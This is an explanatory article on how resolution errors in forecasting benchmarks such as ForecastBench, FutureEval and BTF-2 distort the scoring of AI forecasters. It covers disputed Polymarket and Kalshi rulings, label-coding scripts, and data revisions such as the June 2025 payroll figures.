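# Resolution errors in benchmarks that score AI forecasting systems

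## How a resolved question becomes a test of an AI forecaster

A forecasting benchmark is a set of questions about future events and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well AI systems, mostly large language models with access to news or web search, assign probabilities to events such as election results, court rulings and price movements. The system states a probability, someone later records what happened, and a formula compares the two. All accuracy figures and leaderboard rankings depend on that record, which sometimes contains mistakes, called resolution errors.

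### The life of one question

In April 2023 Metaculus, a website where people publish probability forecasts on public questions, asked, "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" SpaceX, which makes the Starship rocket, had received a launch licence on 14 April and had called off an attempt on the 17th because of a frozen valve. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the whole record of this question.

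The headline wording leaves some cases unclear, such as the rocket exploding on the pad. The resolution criteria are the written rules that settle such cases by fixing which facts make a question Yes or No. Here they required Starship to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. The answer would have been No if the rocket had exploded on the pad, but Yes if it had cleared the pad and broken up minutes later. Many criteria also name a resolution source, which is the website, dataset or report used to determine the outcome. This question has none, presumably because a launch of that size is hard to miss.

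Forecasting opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April. Metaculus combined the individual forecasts into a running crowd forecast, which began at 0.725 and moved between about 0.65 and 0.79. It stood at 0.734 on 20 April, when the rocket lifted off and the question resolved Yes, ten days early. Resolution is the decision that fixes a question's official outcome, and the resolver is the person, committee or, increasingly, AI system that makes it. In Halawi and colleagues' dataset, this Yes is stored as the number 1.0, called the label. The label is the only information about the launch that enters the scoring formula.

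In a backtest, an AI system forecasts questions whose outcomes are already known, using only earlier information so that it can't see the answer. Halawi and colleagues gave their models only news articles published before a simulated forecast date, and they spaced five such dates at growing intervals between the question's opening and its planned close. For the Starship question, the dates fall roughly 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after opening. The last three fall after the launch, so they are dropped. Spacing the dates up to the actual resolution would have kept all five, but the compressed schedule would have hinted at Yes, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline usually resolves early only if it happens.

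### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better. The crowd's last Starship forecast earns (0.734 − 1)², or about 0.071. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 earn the following, with 0.5 for comparison:

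| Forecast | Brier score on a Yes | Brier score on a No | Log score on a Yes | Log score on a No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.511 | −0.916 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The Brier and log scores penalize confident wrong forecasts differently. If a question resolves No, a forecast of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.980, and raising the forecast to 0.999 increases the score only to 0.998, since the penalty can never exceed 1. The same change lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9, and the log score has no lower limit. In Metaculus's tournaments for AI systems, its software rejects numeric forecasts that place almost no probability inside the question's stated range, partly to avoid extremely negative scores.

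Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If the true chance of a Yes is p, a forecast f has an expected Brier score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is the penalty for the forecast's error, and it is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a forecaster scored this way does best by rounding every belief above one half to 1 and every belief below it to 0.

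### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6, and one forecaster says 0.6 while another says 0.9. The event happens 60 per cent of the time, and when it does, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.16. The worse forecaster therefore usually scores better on a single question like this one.

Averaging over many questions corrects this, but slowly. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.09 per question, but the gap on any one question is either −0.15 or +0.45, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. It takes around 43 independent questions of this type before the expected gap is twice its standard error. The gaps between good AI systems are much smaller. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared two successive versions of Google's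 Gemini model on 1,417 questions and found a difference of 0.009, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.016. They calculate that a gain of 0.010 equals a ten-point advantage on every question, or a fifty-point advantage on one question in 25. Real questions are also not independent. Several may depend on the same event, so Metaculus gives some of its tournament questions lower weights.

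Large sets of resolved questions are scarce. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports about 500 resolved questions in four years of the Good Judgment Project, the best-known human forecasting tournament, and about 12,000 in a decade of Metaculus. Much of the design of AI forecasting benchmarks is a response to this shortage.

### Where the questions and labels come from

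Early benchmark builders scraped questions from public forecasting tournaments. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built Autocast, a static test set (one assembled once from questions already asked), by collecting 6,707 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. About half had not yet resolved, and those stayed out of the test portion. The labels came from the tournaments, but to balance Yes and No answers, the researchers had a language model negate some questions, flipped the labels to match, and checked the new wording by hand. They described the tournament questions as "always unambiguous" given the full description. That looks optimistic now, since Metaculus has had to withdraw nearly a tenth of the questions in one of its own recent tournaments.

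Two years later, Halawi and colleagues scraped a larger set of 48,754 questions from five platforms. After filtering, they kept 5,516 yes-or-no questions and used 914 of them, all opened in June 2023 or later, as the test set. The labels are again the outcomes the platforms recorded.

Static question sets become less useful as tests over time. Once a newer model's training data cover the period in question, the model may remember the outcomes, and developers' stated training cut-off dates are not fully reliable. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this case in *ForecastBench* for a live benchmark, in which systems submit forecasts before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, with a new round every two weeks. The original rounds had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two simpler questions. Since a redesign in 2025, each round has had 250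 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

Market questions come from the prediction markets and forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example from September 2025 is whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The platform's resolution is the label. Because such questions can take years to resolve, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before, which is replaced by the real outcome once it is known.

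A dataset question is made by filling in a template with figures from a regularly updated public source, which also supplies the answer. Two questions from the same round asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later, according to Wikipedia, and whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average, according to ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. A single dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, each with its own resolution date.

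The overall ForecastBench score gives equal weight to market questions and dataset questions, regardless of how many have resolved in each half. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark's code and data, that the human comparison group's 57 resolved market questions therefore carry as much weight as its 521 dataset questions. For that group, a single market label counts about nine times as much as a dataset label. New systems wait 50 days before they enter the ranking, so that enough outcomes accumulate. Since March 2026, the headline number has been a rescaled Brier score, (1 − √Brier) × 100, on which a constant forecast of 0.5 earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100.

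Metaculus runs the other large live benchmark, FutureEval, as a series of tournaments between AI forecasting bots. In the spring 2026 season, it put 327 questions to 173 bots, opening one every two hours and closing it an hour and a half later. Just over half were yes-or-no questions; the rest asked for a number or a choice among options. Ten professional forecasters answered 100 of the same questions. They had three days for each, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus uses its own resolutions as the labels, often basing them on a named source. For example, it resolved a question on the average American petrol price in April 2026 as $4.103, using figures from the US Energy Information Administration.

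FutureEval scores are logarithmic and relative. When a question resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for Yes to the professionals'. When a question resolves No, the same formula uses the probabilities for No. If the bots give Yes a probability of 0.9 and the professionals give it 0.6, the bots gain about 41 points if the question resolves Yes and lose about 139 if it resolves No.

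Because live tests are slow and nobody can rerun them under the same conditions, backtests have returned, now with machine-written questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that writes and resolves forecasting questions. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, drew the questions for its benchmark Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2) from this system. The questions date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. Agents research them in a frozen collection of web pages, about 10,100 per question, captured before the outcomes. AI also supplies the labels. According to FutureSearch, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro each resolve the question, and Claude Opus 4.5 breaks ties. Each published row includes the criteria, the label and a written explanation of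 the resolution with citations, which makes the labels unusually easy to check. The counts that FutureSearch gives, 385 Yes and 1,027 No, fall five short of the 1,417 questions. A successor, BTF-3, has 2,386 resolved questions.

A frozen archive prevents a model from looking up the answer, but the answer may still be in the model's training data. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, seemed to use information from after the questions' dates.

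### The label in place of the event

Neither scoring formula has a term for doubt about the outcome. Whatever value sits in the label column goes in as 0 or 1.

One BTF-2 question shows how a small detail can lead to a wrong label. It asked whether ASUU, the union of Nigeria's university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had begun a strike on 13 October and suspended it on 22 October. That strike lasted more than a week, mostly inside the window, but the criteria exclude any strike that started before 15 October. No later strike qualified, so the correct label is No. In the research log that Liptay and colleagues publish, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 first concluded that the existing strike had already met the condition for Yes. Two steps later it noticed the exclusion, and it finally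 forecast a 72 per cent chance of a new strike. A stronger forecaster built by the same researchers gave 30 per cent.

With the correct label, the Brier scores are 0.518 for the first forecast and 0.090 for the second. If a resolver had made the agent's initial mistake and not caught it, the label would have been Yes, the scores would have been 0.078 and 0.490, and the ranking of the two forecasters would have been reversed.

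Scores alone would not reveal that a question was mislabelled, meaning that its label differs from what the criteria, correctly applied, would give. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50 per cent. They offer several possible reasons, including missing evidence, questions too hard for the agent, and unlikely outcomes. A wrong label would produce the same pattern. The researchers had already removed questions they thought at risk of incorrect resolution, so such cases may well be few. But they chose the 200 partly because an earlier model had scored badly on them, and choosing questions that way also tends to select mislabelled ones.

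The most obvious fault in the record is a wrong label. Organisers also annul, or withdraw, questions that yield no usable outcome because the wording was ambiguous or flawed or nobody could check the facts. In FutureEval's spring season, they annulled 30 of 327 questions. The harm is less visible when a question that should be annulled receives a Yes or No anyway. Some outcomes also depend on which source the resolver reads, and when. ForecastBench resolves its dataset questions to the latest available figures, which the datasets' maintainers revise as new information arrives. A question about riots in the Philippines up to 27 December can therefore get one label in January and the opposite label in March without the resolver making a mistake on either date.

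## Who decides the outcome and what the benchmark copies

A label can record what happened, what the resolution criteria imply, or what the platform ruled. These are the same on most questions. In June 2026 they differed over a tiny sale of bitcoin, and the outcome of a contract with $301 million in trading volume depended on which one was used.

### A bitcoin sale in the last week of May

The contract was on Polymarket, a prediction market whose traders buy shares that pay $1 if an outcome occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Yes shares would pay if Strategy, a company known for buying and holding bitcoin, sold any by 31 May. On 1 June Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 of its more than 843,000 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, described to its clients what happened next. The price of a Yes share jumped from 10 cents to about 80. At 1 pm Eastern Time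 Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes shares fell below one cent within seconds. Traders twice challenged a proposed ruling of No, which sent the matter to a vote. The Block (2026) reported in *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* that 98.6 per cent of the voting power backed No.

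Both camps accepted that the sale took place before the deadline, but they disagreed about the criteria. The original question was whether Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline, with the company's own information and blockchain records as the main resolution source. Supporters of No argued that without public confirmation by 31 May there was nothing to resolve on. That rule would be workable, and an earlier Polymarket contract, on whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit, included it explicitly. Under that contract's criteria, reproduced in Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, only images both taken and released within the window count. The Strategy criteria did not require anyone to announce the sale in time, so Yes is the better answer on the text that traders had when they bought. Galaxy, which held Yes shares and stood to gain, took the same view.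 The contracts with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved to Yes without dispute.

The suit market failed at a different stage. In late June 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Everyone could see the clothes, but the criteria did not define a suit and relied on a consensus of credible reporting. The BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, but in May the voters who settle Polymarket's disputes had ruled that a similar outfit was not one. The market went to Yes on 1 July and then, after a dispute, to No. The press coverage favours Yes, though someone could reasonably challenge either label.

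Polymarket had similar trouble with a contract about its own business. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether it would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the company quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers, and that traders then argued over whether this counted as "live".

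Other rulings are wrong. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market* reports that a $217,000 market on a July 2025 baseball game resolved for the Los Angeles Dodgers, although the Houston Astros had beaten them 18–1. An event can also happen but fail to meet the criteria, without any mistake by the resolver, as with the Nigerian lecturers' strike that began two days too early to count.

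| Question | What happened | What the criteria imply | What the resolver ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May? | It sold 32 | Yes on the original text, No with the later note | No |
| Will Zelensky wear a suit before July? | He wore a tailored jacket and a shirt | Unclear, leaning Yes | No |
| Astros or Dodgers? | The Astros won 18–1 | Astros | Dodgers |
| Will Nigerian lecturers declare a week-long strike? | They held one, but it began before the window | No | No |

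### Who rules, and who can overrule

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve the site's public questions. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract and says it will follow a reasonable reading of the written text wherever it can. A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Administrators choose Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, such as when reports conflict, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. Metaculus scores neither, so both count as annulled for a benchmark. The site had no separate Annulled option before April 2023, so older records use Ambiguous for both cases.

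These rulings can surprise a forecaster who reads only the headline. One question asked whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. Facebook already had such a feature when the question opened, but the question's author didn't know. Metaculus ruled the question Ambiguous, reasoning that it was about the first occurrence of something that had already happened.

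Metaculus forecasters who disagree with a ruling tag the administrators in a comment. An objection needs stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. Metaculus re-resolves a question when it finds that the ruling was wrong given the information available at the time. Some questions allow for re-resolution in their criteria, as when an election question resolves on the first call and changes if the final count disagrees. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority over the outcome.

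On Manifold, the user who creates a market normally resolves it, though moderators can correct a bad ruling. Quality therefore depends heavily on the creator. Karger and colleagues limit this risk in ForecastBench by preferring markets with a lot of trading, which they found tend to have better questions.

Polymarket has the most elaborate procedure. As Polymarket describes it, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Other people then have two hours to object, and if nobody does, the proposal becomes the result. Objecting requires a bond of the same amount and starts a second round of proposals. A second objection sends the question to holders of UMA, a digital token issued by the separate protocol that Polymarket uses for its rulings, who debate for one or two days and then vote for about two more. For markets on whether a price will rise or fall, a program instead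 decides the outcome by comparing two average prices from a data feed.

In practice the process is less open than that account suggests. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, a security review of the code that links Polymarket's newer contracts to UMA, describes a managed system in which administrators can control settlement and restrict who may propose an outcome. PolyNode, a service that streams Polymarket data, lists a separate event type for markets that an administrator resolves by hand.

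The voters are also less independent than a jury. Galaxy cites a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the contract under review. Polymarket's "additional context" notes, like the one on the Strategy sale, formally only guide the voters and cannot change a question's basic intent, but according to Galaxy, voters have never overturned one.

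Polymarket cannot reverse a result once the UMA process has finished. In a disputed 2024 market, it paid traders refunds instead. The refunds presumably left the recorded outcome unchanged, so a benchmark could copy a ruling that Polymarket had compensated traders for.

Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, decides outcomes itself rather than by token vote. ForecastBench does not use its markets, but the data are public and other benchmark builders can use them. Kalshi's *Market FAQs* says that most markets settle within a few hours, using results from a source agency such as a sports league or a government office. A market first becomes "determined", which starts a timer. If someone challenges the result before the timer runs out, Kalshi marks the market "disputed". If Kalshi changes its ruling, the status becomes "amended" and the timer restarts. Only "finalized" means that Kalshi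 has paid the traders and the process is over.

### How the platforms code their results

All of these platforms have outcomes other than Yes and No, but they code them differently. The table gives the values for yes-or-no questions. It also covers a widely available copy of Polymarket's records kept by Dune, a blockchain data company, because researchers may find the copy easier to query than the original.

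| Source | Yes | No | Neither | Part-way value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Yes | No | Ambiguous or Annulled | none |
| Manifold | YES | NO | CANCEL | MKT, with a probability |
| Polymarket | full payout to the first outcome | full payout to the second | half to each | none |
| Dune's copy of Polymarket | yes | no | 50/50 | none |
| Kalshi | yes | no | void | scalar |

Polymarket voters use the 50-50 result when neither outcome applies. Polymarket's *Resolution* calls this rare and says each share then pays 50 cents. Voters can also decide that a proposal came too early, which leaves the market unresolved for now. Kalshi's developer reference page *Settlement* defines "void" as cancelling the market and returning every position at its original cost, while "scalar" means settlement at a specific value. Manifold's MKT option resolves a market to a percentage, which a creator might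 choose when an event half happened.

The simplest script for filling a benchmark's label column writes 1 when the result is "yes" and 0 otherwise. It would label every cancelled, ambiguous, annulled and part-way result in the table as No. Most of these errors are missed annulments, and all of them come from the script rather than the platforms. Because they all add No labels, a forecaster that leans towards No would gain from them even if it knew nothing about the events.

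Scripts that read prices instead of results can make a different error, recording an outcome before the market has resolved. Polymarket's *Market Details* documents the main data feed, which gives a market's outcomes and their prices as two parallel lists and includes a field called "closed". That field is true both for markets that have resolved and for markets that have only stopped trading. The page's example, a market on whether the United States will confirm that aliens exist, has prices of 0.085 for Yes and 0.915 for No. If a similar market closed at those prices before anyone ruled on it, a script that rounds the closing price would record No, and the benchmark would score models against traders' opinion.

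Rounding also gives a 50-50 result an arbitrary label. In Python, the language most researchers use for this work, 0.5 rounds to 0, so the label is No. A script that instead checks whether the price is at least 0.5 would label the same result Yes. Programmers are unlikely to notice in either case, because the data contain few such results and the script runs without an error.

The order of the outcomes can also cause errors. In Dune's *polymarket_polygon.market_details*, "yes" in the outcome column means only that the first-listed side won. In a market between two baseball teams, the sides have team names and no share is labelled "Yes". If a builder turned such a market into the question "Will the Dodgers win?" when the Astros were listed first, copying the outcome column would reverse the label whichever team won. A script that searches for shares labelled "Yes" would find none and either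 drop the market or default to No.

### Copying too early, or copying the wrong text

A benchmark's copy of a result can become wrong if the platform later changes that result. The suit market stood at Yes on 1 July 2025, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, and a dataset assembled that afternoon could have kept the Yes permanently. Under Polymarket's rules, a result that traders can still dispute is only a proposal, and Polymarket's *Get resolution state* lists the first proposal, the second proposal and the final settlement price as separate fields. A benchmark makes the same mistake on Kalshi if it saves a result at "determined" without waiting for "finalized". The error is harder to prevent on Metaculus, where a question can be re-resolved well after the original ruling, and the only protection is to check again.

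ForecastBench updates its stored resolution values every night, which should catch most reversals as long as the system keeps checking questions after they resolve. One-off collections such as Autocast have no routine updates, so their labels are only as accurate as the platforms' records were on the day of the download, and someone has to look for any later corrections.

Errors can also enter the criteria when they are copied. CryptoSlate's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* reproduces the Strategy contract with that date in the title, but its criteria give the deadline as 31 December 2025. Polymarket ran the contract as a series with many deadlines, and the text probably came from an earlier contract in the series. The error would have no visible effect on the May contract, because the label is No under either date. If the same text were attached to the June contract, a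 model that read it carefully would answer No with near certainty and be penalized heavily, because the recorded outcome is Yes.

A later user can detect only as much of this as the fields the builder kept allow. Dune's table has two rows for every market, one for each side, so counting rows doubles the number of questions. It records when each row last changed, which helps to spot a reversed ruling, but it has no column for disputes or later changes to the rules. Polymarket's own feed has separate fields for whether anyone disputed the resolution, whether it went to arbitration, and whether the rules changed after the question was posed. A builder who saved those three fields could find most cases like the Strategy sale in seconds.

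A dataset of market events on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, stores the status of the ground truth separately from the resolved label, so a pending or cancelled event doesn't have to be wrongly labeled 0. It also records the end date, closing date and resolution date separately. This matters for backtests because Dune warns that Polymarket's published end dates are often inaccurate, and a builder who relied on them could give a model news from after the outcome.

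### Forecasting the event or forecasting the resolver

ForecastBench avoids choosing between a market's criteria and the platform's ruling by scoring forecasts against the ruling. Under the criteria in its question files, a market question resolves "to the outcome of the question found at" the platform's page. Karger and colleagues ask forecasters for the probability that the question will resolve positively, and add in parentheses that this means whether the underlying event will occur. These were different questions for the Strategy contract. After 1 pm on 1 June, someone who was certain of the sale should have given the event a probability of nearly 100 per cent and a positive resolution a probability of nearly zero.

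Under this definition, a label that copies a platform's wrong ruling does not count as an error. No is probably the wrong label for the Strategy sale under Polymarket's original criteria, but it is correct under ForecastBench's criteria because Polymarket ruled No. An audit that compared ForecastBench's labels with the platforms' pages would not detect this kind of mistake.

There are good reasons for a benchmark to copy the ruling. A program can easily check it every night. A benchmark that applied the criteria afresh would need its own resolver for a large number of questions, and that resolver would make mistakes too. The question bank that Karger and colleagues first described held 2,060 market questions, 915 of them from Polymarket. Traders are betting on the ruling, and ForecastBench scores unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast, so it would make little sense to judge the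 crowd and the models by different outcomes. Forecasters also know the target beforehand, unlike the Strategy traders.

The cost is that the benchmark partly measures skill at predicting referees. Suppose a forecaster believes that the criteria will be met with probability p. Let a be the chance that the resolver says Yes if they are met, and b the chance that it says Yes if they are not. The probability of a Yes ruling is then

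q = pa + (1 − p)b.

Under the Brier score, the best forecast is q, and reporting p instead worsens the score by (q − p)² on average. On a clear question, a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, so p and q are almost the same. On a doubtful question with p = 0.9, a = 0.9 and b = 0.02, q is about 0.81, and reporting p worsens the score by about 0.008 on average. That is nearly as large as the average gap between the two Gemini versions that Liptay and colleagues compared, but it applies only to doubtful questions.

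Closing that gap requires knowing how UMA voters ruled in similar cases. Before the suit ruling, a well-prepared forecaster would have looked up how they ruled on the similar outfit in May. Galaxy notes that some of these precedents sit in community archives and chat threads that most traders have never seen. A model with web search might find them and score better, but it would have learned little about Ukraine or anything else outside Polymarket. Galaxy argues that a market that resolves against the facts stops pricing events, and that what it prices instead is worthless. That criticism is fair for disputed questions but too harsh for a whole benchmark, where most questions leave the resolver nothing to interpret. Galaxy proposes fixing the criteria when a market opens and stating whether the event or its public confirmation must fall before the deadline. Benchmark builders could specify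 the latter in the questions they write themselves.

How much the distinction matters overall depends on how often wording is open to dispute, and the figures are rough. Galaxy counted more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets in 2026 by early June, already more than in all of 2025. PolyNode puts ordinary resolutions at 200 or more an hour when many sports events are on, so the disputed share is probably well under 1 per cent. But most resolutions in those busy hours are match results, which are seldom disputed. ForecastBench spreads its sample evenly across subjects, so its disputed share may be higher.

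Disputes are also an imperfect sign of bad wording. Some arise only because an outcome was proposed too early, and few people will risk $750 to dispute an obscure market, however unclear its criteria are. Metaculus annulled 9 per cent of the questions in its spring tournament. That is a fuller count because administrators look at every question, though the wording was not always the reason for annulment. For market questions on politics, business and technology, the share with seriously doubtful criteria probably lies between the dispute rate and 9 per cent, and nothing published so far narrows that range much.

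## Outcomes that change with the source and the date

President Trump signed a funding bill late in the evening of 12 November 2025, ending a 43-day shutdown of the US federal government. Polymarket's resolver followed the market's criteria correctly but recorded the end date as 13 November, because the criteria relied on a particular government web page that changed a day late.

### A source that lags or fails

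*End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* (Squiffs and Capozzalo, 2025) quotes the rule that the market would resolve to the first day on which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the federal civil service, announced that the government was open. Many traders thought the deciding event was Trump's signing. Yes shares for 12 November peaked at 97 cents before he signed, fell to 72 cents by 11 pm and were at one cent after midnight, when the OPM page still showed a shutdown.

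*When prediction markets fail*, an essay on how contracts resolve, blames the source, saying that traders who had the right date lost their money to "a website admin's delay". Squiffs and Capozzalo put more of the blame on the traders, since Polymarket had told them to read the rules in a large banner on the market. No is the correct label for 12 November under those rules, but the question is a poor test of forecasting. A model that gave 12 November a probability of 0.97 would have been right about Congress and the president, yet its Brier score would have been 0.94.

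A lag affects some questions more than others. Accrue's *When will the Government shutdown end?* reproduces a second version of the contract, which used the same OPM page but asked about ranges of several days. The delay made no difference to that version, and Orrery's *The market moved* shows the range from 12 to 15 November at 100 cents. A one-day lag always changes the answer to "Did it end on the 12th?", but it changes the answer to a question with a four-day range or a deadline only if the event falls on the last day. This happened with Strategy's bitcoin sale, which was disclosed a day after the deadline. Builders who write their own questions can use wide windows, or give the source a few extra days to report an event that happened inside the window.

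Sometimes a figure is never published. The same shutdown stopped several agencies from collecting data, and The FRED Blog's *A blank space* (2026) warns that some of the gaps will probably stay blank. FRED is the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and one of ForecastBench's five dataset sources. One gap is the unemployment rate for October 2025, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics never published, so a question about that rate has no correct Yes or No answer. If a program filled the gap with September's figure, the question "Will the rate have increased since September?" would compare that figure with itself and falsely resolve No. The same error would occur in every series whose gap was filled this way, and each false No would be a missed annulment.

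Someone can also tamper with a source. *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that resolved from a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the result. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. Its question on Summer McIntosh's swimming record also leaves open whether to use the page as it read on the resolution date or a later version describing that date. The two will nearly always agree, and when they don't, a resolver can check the site's public edit history.

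Many machine-written questions name no single source, so the resolver has to search the web. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested this approach on questions generated from news articles, using the AI search service Perplexity as the resolver. Perplexity was right more than 95 per cent of the time. Half of the discrepancies came from contradictory information online, which left the answer unclear even to the researchers, so this problem affected at most about 2.5 per cent of the questions. The researchers considered the risk serious enough to use the Brier score instead of the log score.

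### One event and two rulings

In February 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on who would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B came on stage during Bad Bunny's set. According to the law firm Steptoe, she danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that Kalshi's rules counted singing and dancing as a performance but excluded "just dancing in the background".

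Kalshi judged the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, which Fortune (2026) gives as 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket ruled Yes, and after a dispute it paid Yes holders the full dollar. A benchmark that drew on Polymarket would store 1, while one that drew on Kalshi would store 0.26, or 0 if its script rounded. With rounding, a forecast of 0.8 would have a Brier score of 0.04 on the Polymarket benchmark and 0.64 on the Kalshi one. Neither score is much evidence of the forecaster's skill, so a builder would do better to drop the question.

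Conflicting rulings are an easy way to spot a doubtful label, but only if the two questions are the same. In May 2026 the chair of the US Federal Reserve passed from Jerome Powell to Kevin Warsh. Specula Markets' *When confirmation isn't departure* recounts that Kalshi resolved Yes on whether the United States would confirm a new chair by 15 May, while Polymarket resolved No on whether Powell would depart as chair by 16 May. Powell had stayed on briefly for the handover, so the rulings are compatible, but a program that matched questions by topic would report a conflict. Traders also had trouble distinguishing confirmation from departure, and the price of a Powell departure fell from 89 to about 7 per cent between Friday afternoon and the early hours of Saturday.

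Even a small difference in the required proof can change the correct forecast. Monad, a blockchain company, compares two contracts on US government bitcoin holdings that traded at 51 per cent on Polymarket and 37 per cent on Kalshi. It attributes the gap to the fact that Kalshi required confirmation from the White House or the *New York Times*, while Polymarket accepted proof of the holdings themselves. If that explanation is right, the choice of source changed the price by 14 percentage points.

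### Figures that the source later revises

Government agencies usually publish statistics first as estimates, then revise them as more returns come in. On 3 July 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. It cut the figure to 14,000 on 1 August and revised it to a loss of 13,000 on 5 September. A benchmark question asking "Will US payroll employment rise in June 2025?" would therefore resolve to yes under either of the first two figures and to no under the third.

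| Resolution rule | Figure used | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First release, 3 July | +147,000 | Yes |
| Snapshot on 2 August | +14,000 | Yes |
| Snapshot on 1 October | −13,000 | No |
| Latest available value | depends on the day | Yes until 4 September, No after the next day's revision |

A forecaster who gave Yes a probability of 0.9 would have a Brier score of 0.01 under the first two rules and 0.81 under the third. Two months after the first release, the score under the last rule would change from one value to the other.

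ForecastBench uses the latest available value, so a later correction to the data also corrects the label. This is reasonable because the revised figure is normally closer to what happened, and a forecaster who saw in June that hiring had stalled deserves credit. But scores can change with the labels, so two researchers who download the labels a month apart can get different results from identical forecasts. Labels for old questions are also less likely to change than labels for recent ones, which makes comparisons between old and new models slightly uneven.

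Resolving by first release avoids both problems, but it tests whether a forecaster can predict an agency's first estimate. It also requires someone to have kept that estimate. The St. Louis Fed archives earlier versions of many FRED series in a companion database called ALFRED, but other sources keep less complete records. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data repositories no longer carry the original numbers. A backtest that used one of these repositories would score a forecast about Enron's 2000 earnings against figures that nobody outside the company had at the time, and might also show the model restated figures as background.

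For a leaderboard, a snapshot at a fixed delay is probably the best compromise. It gives every question the same time to settle, and anyone can reproduce the score if the builder saves the value along with its date. Choosing the delay still takes judgement. In the payroll example, a snapshot 30 days after the first release gives Yes and one at 90 days gives No, so the builder should choose the delay before any forecasts come in.

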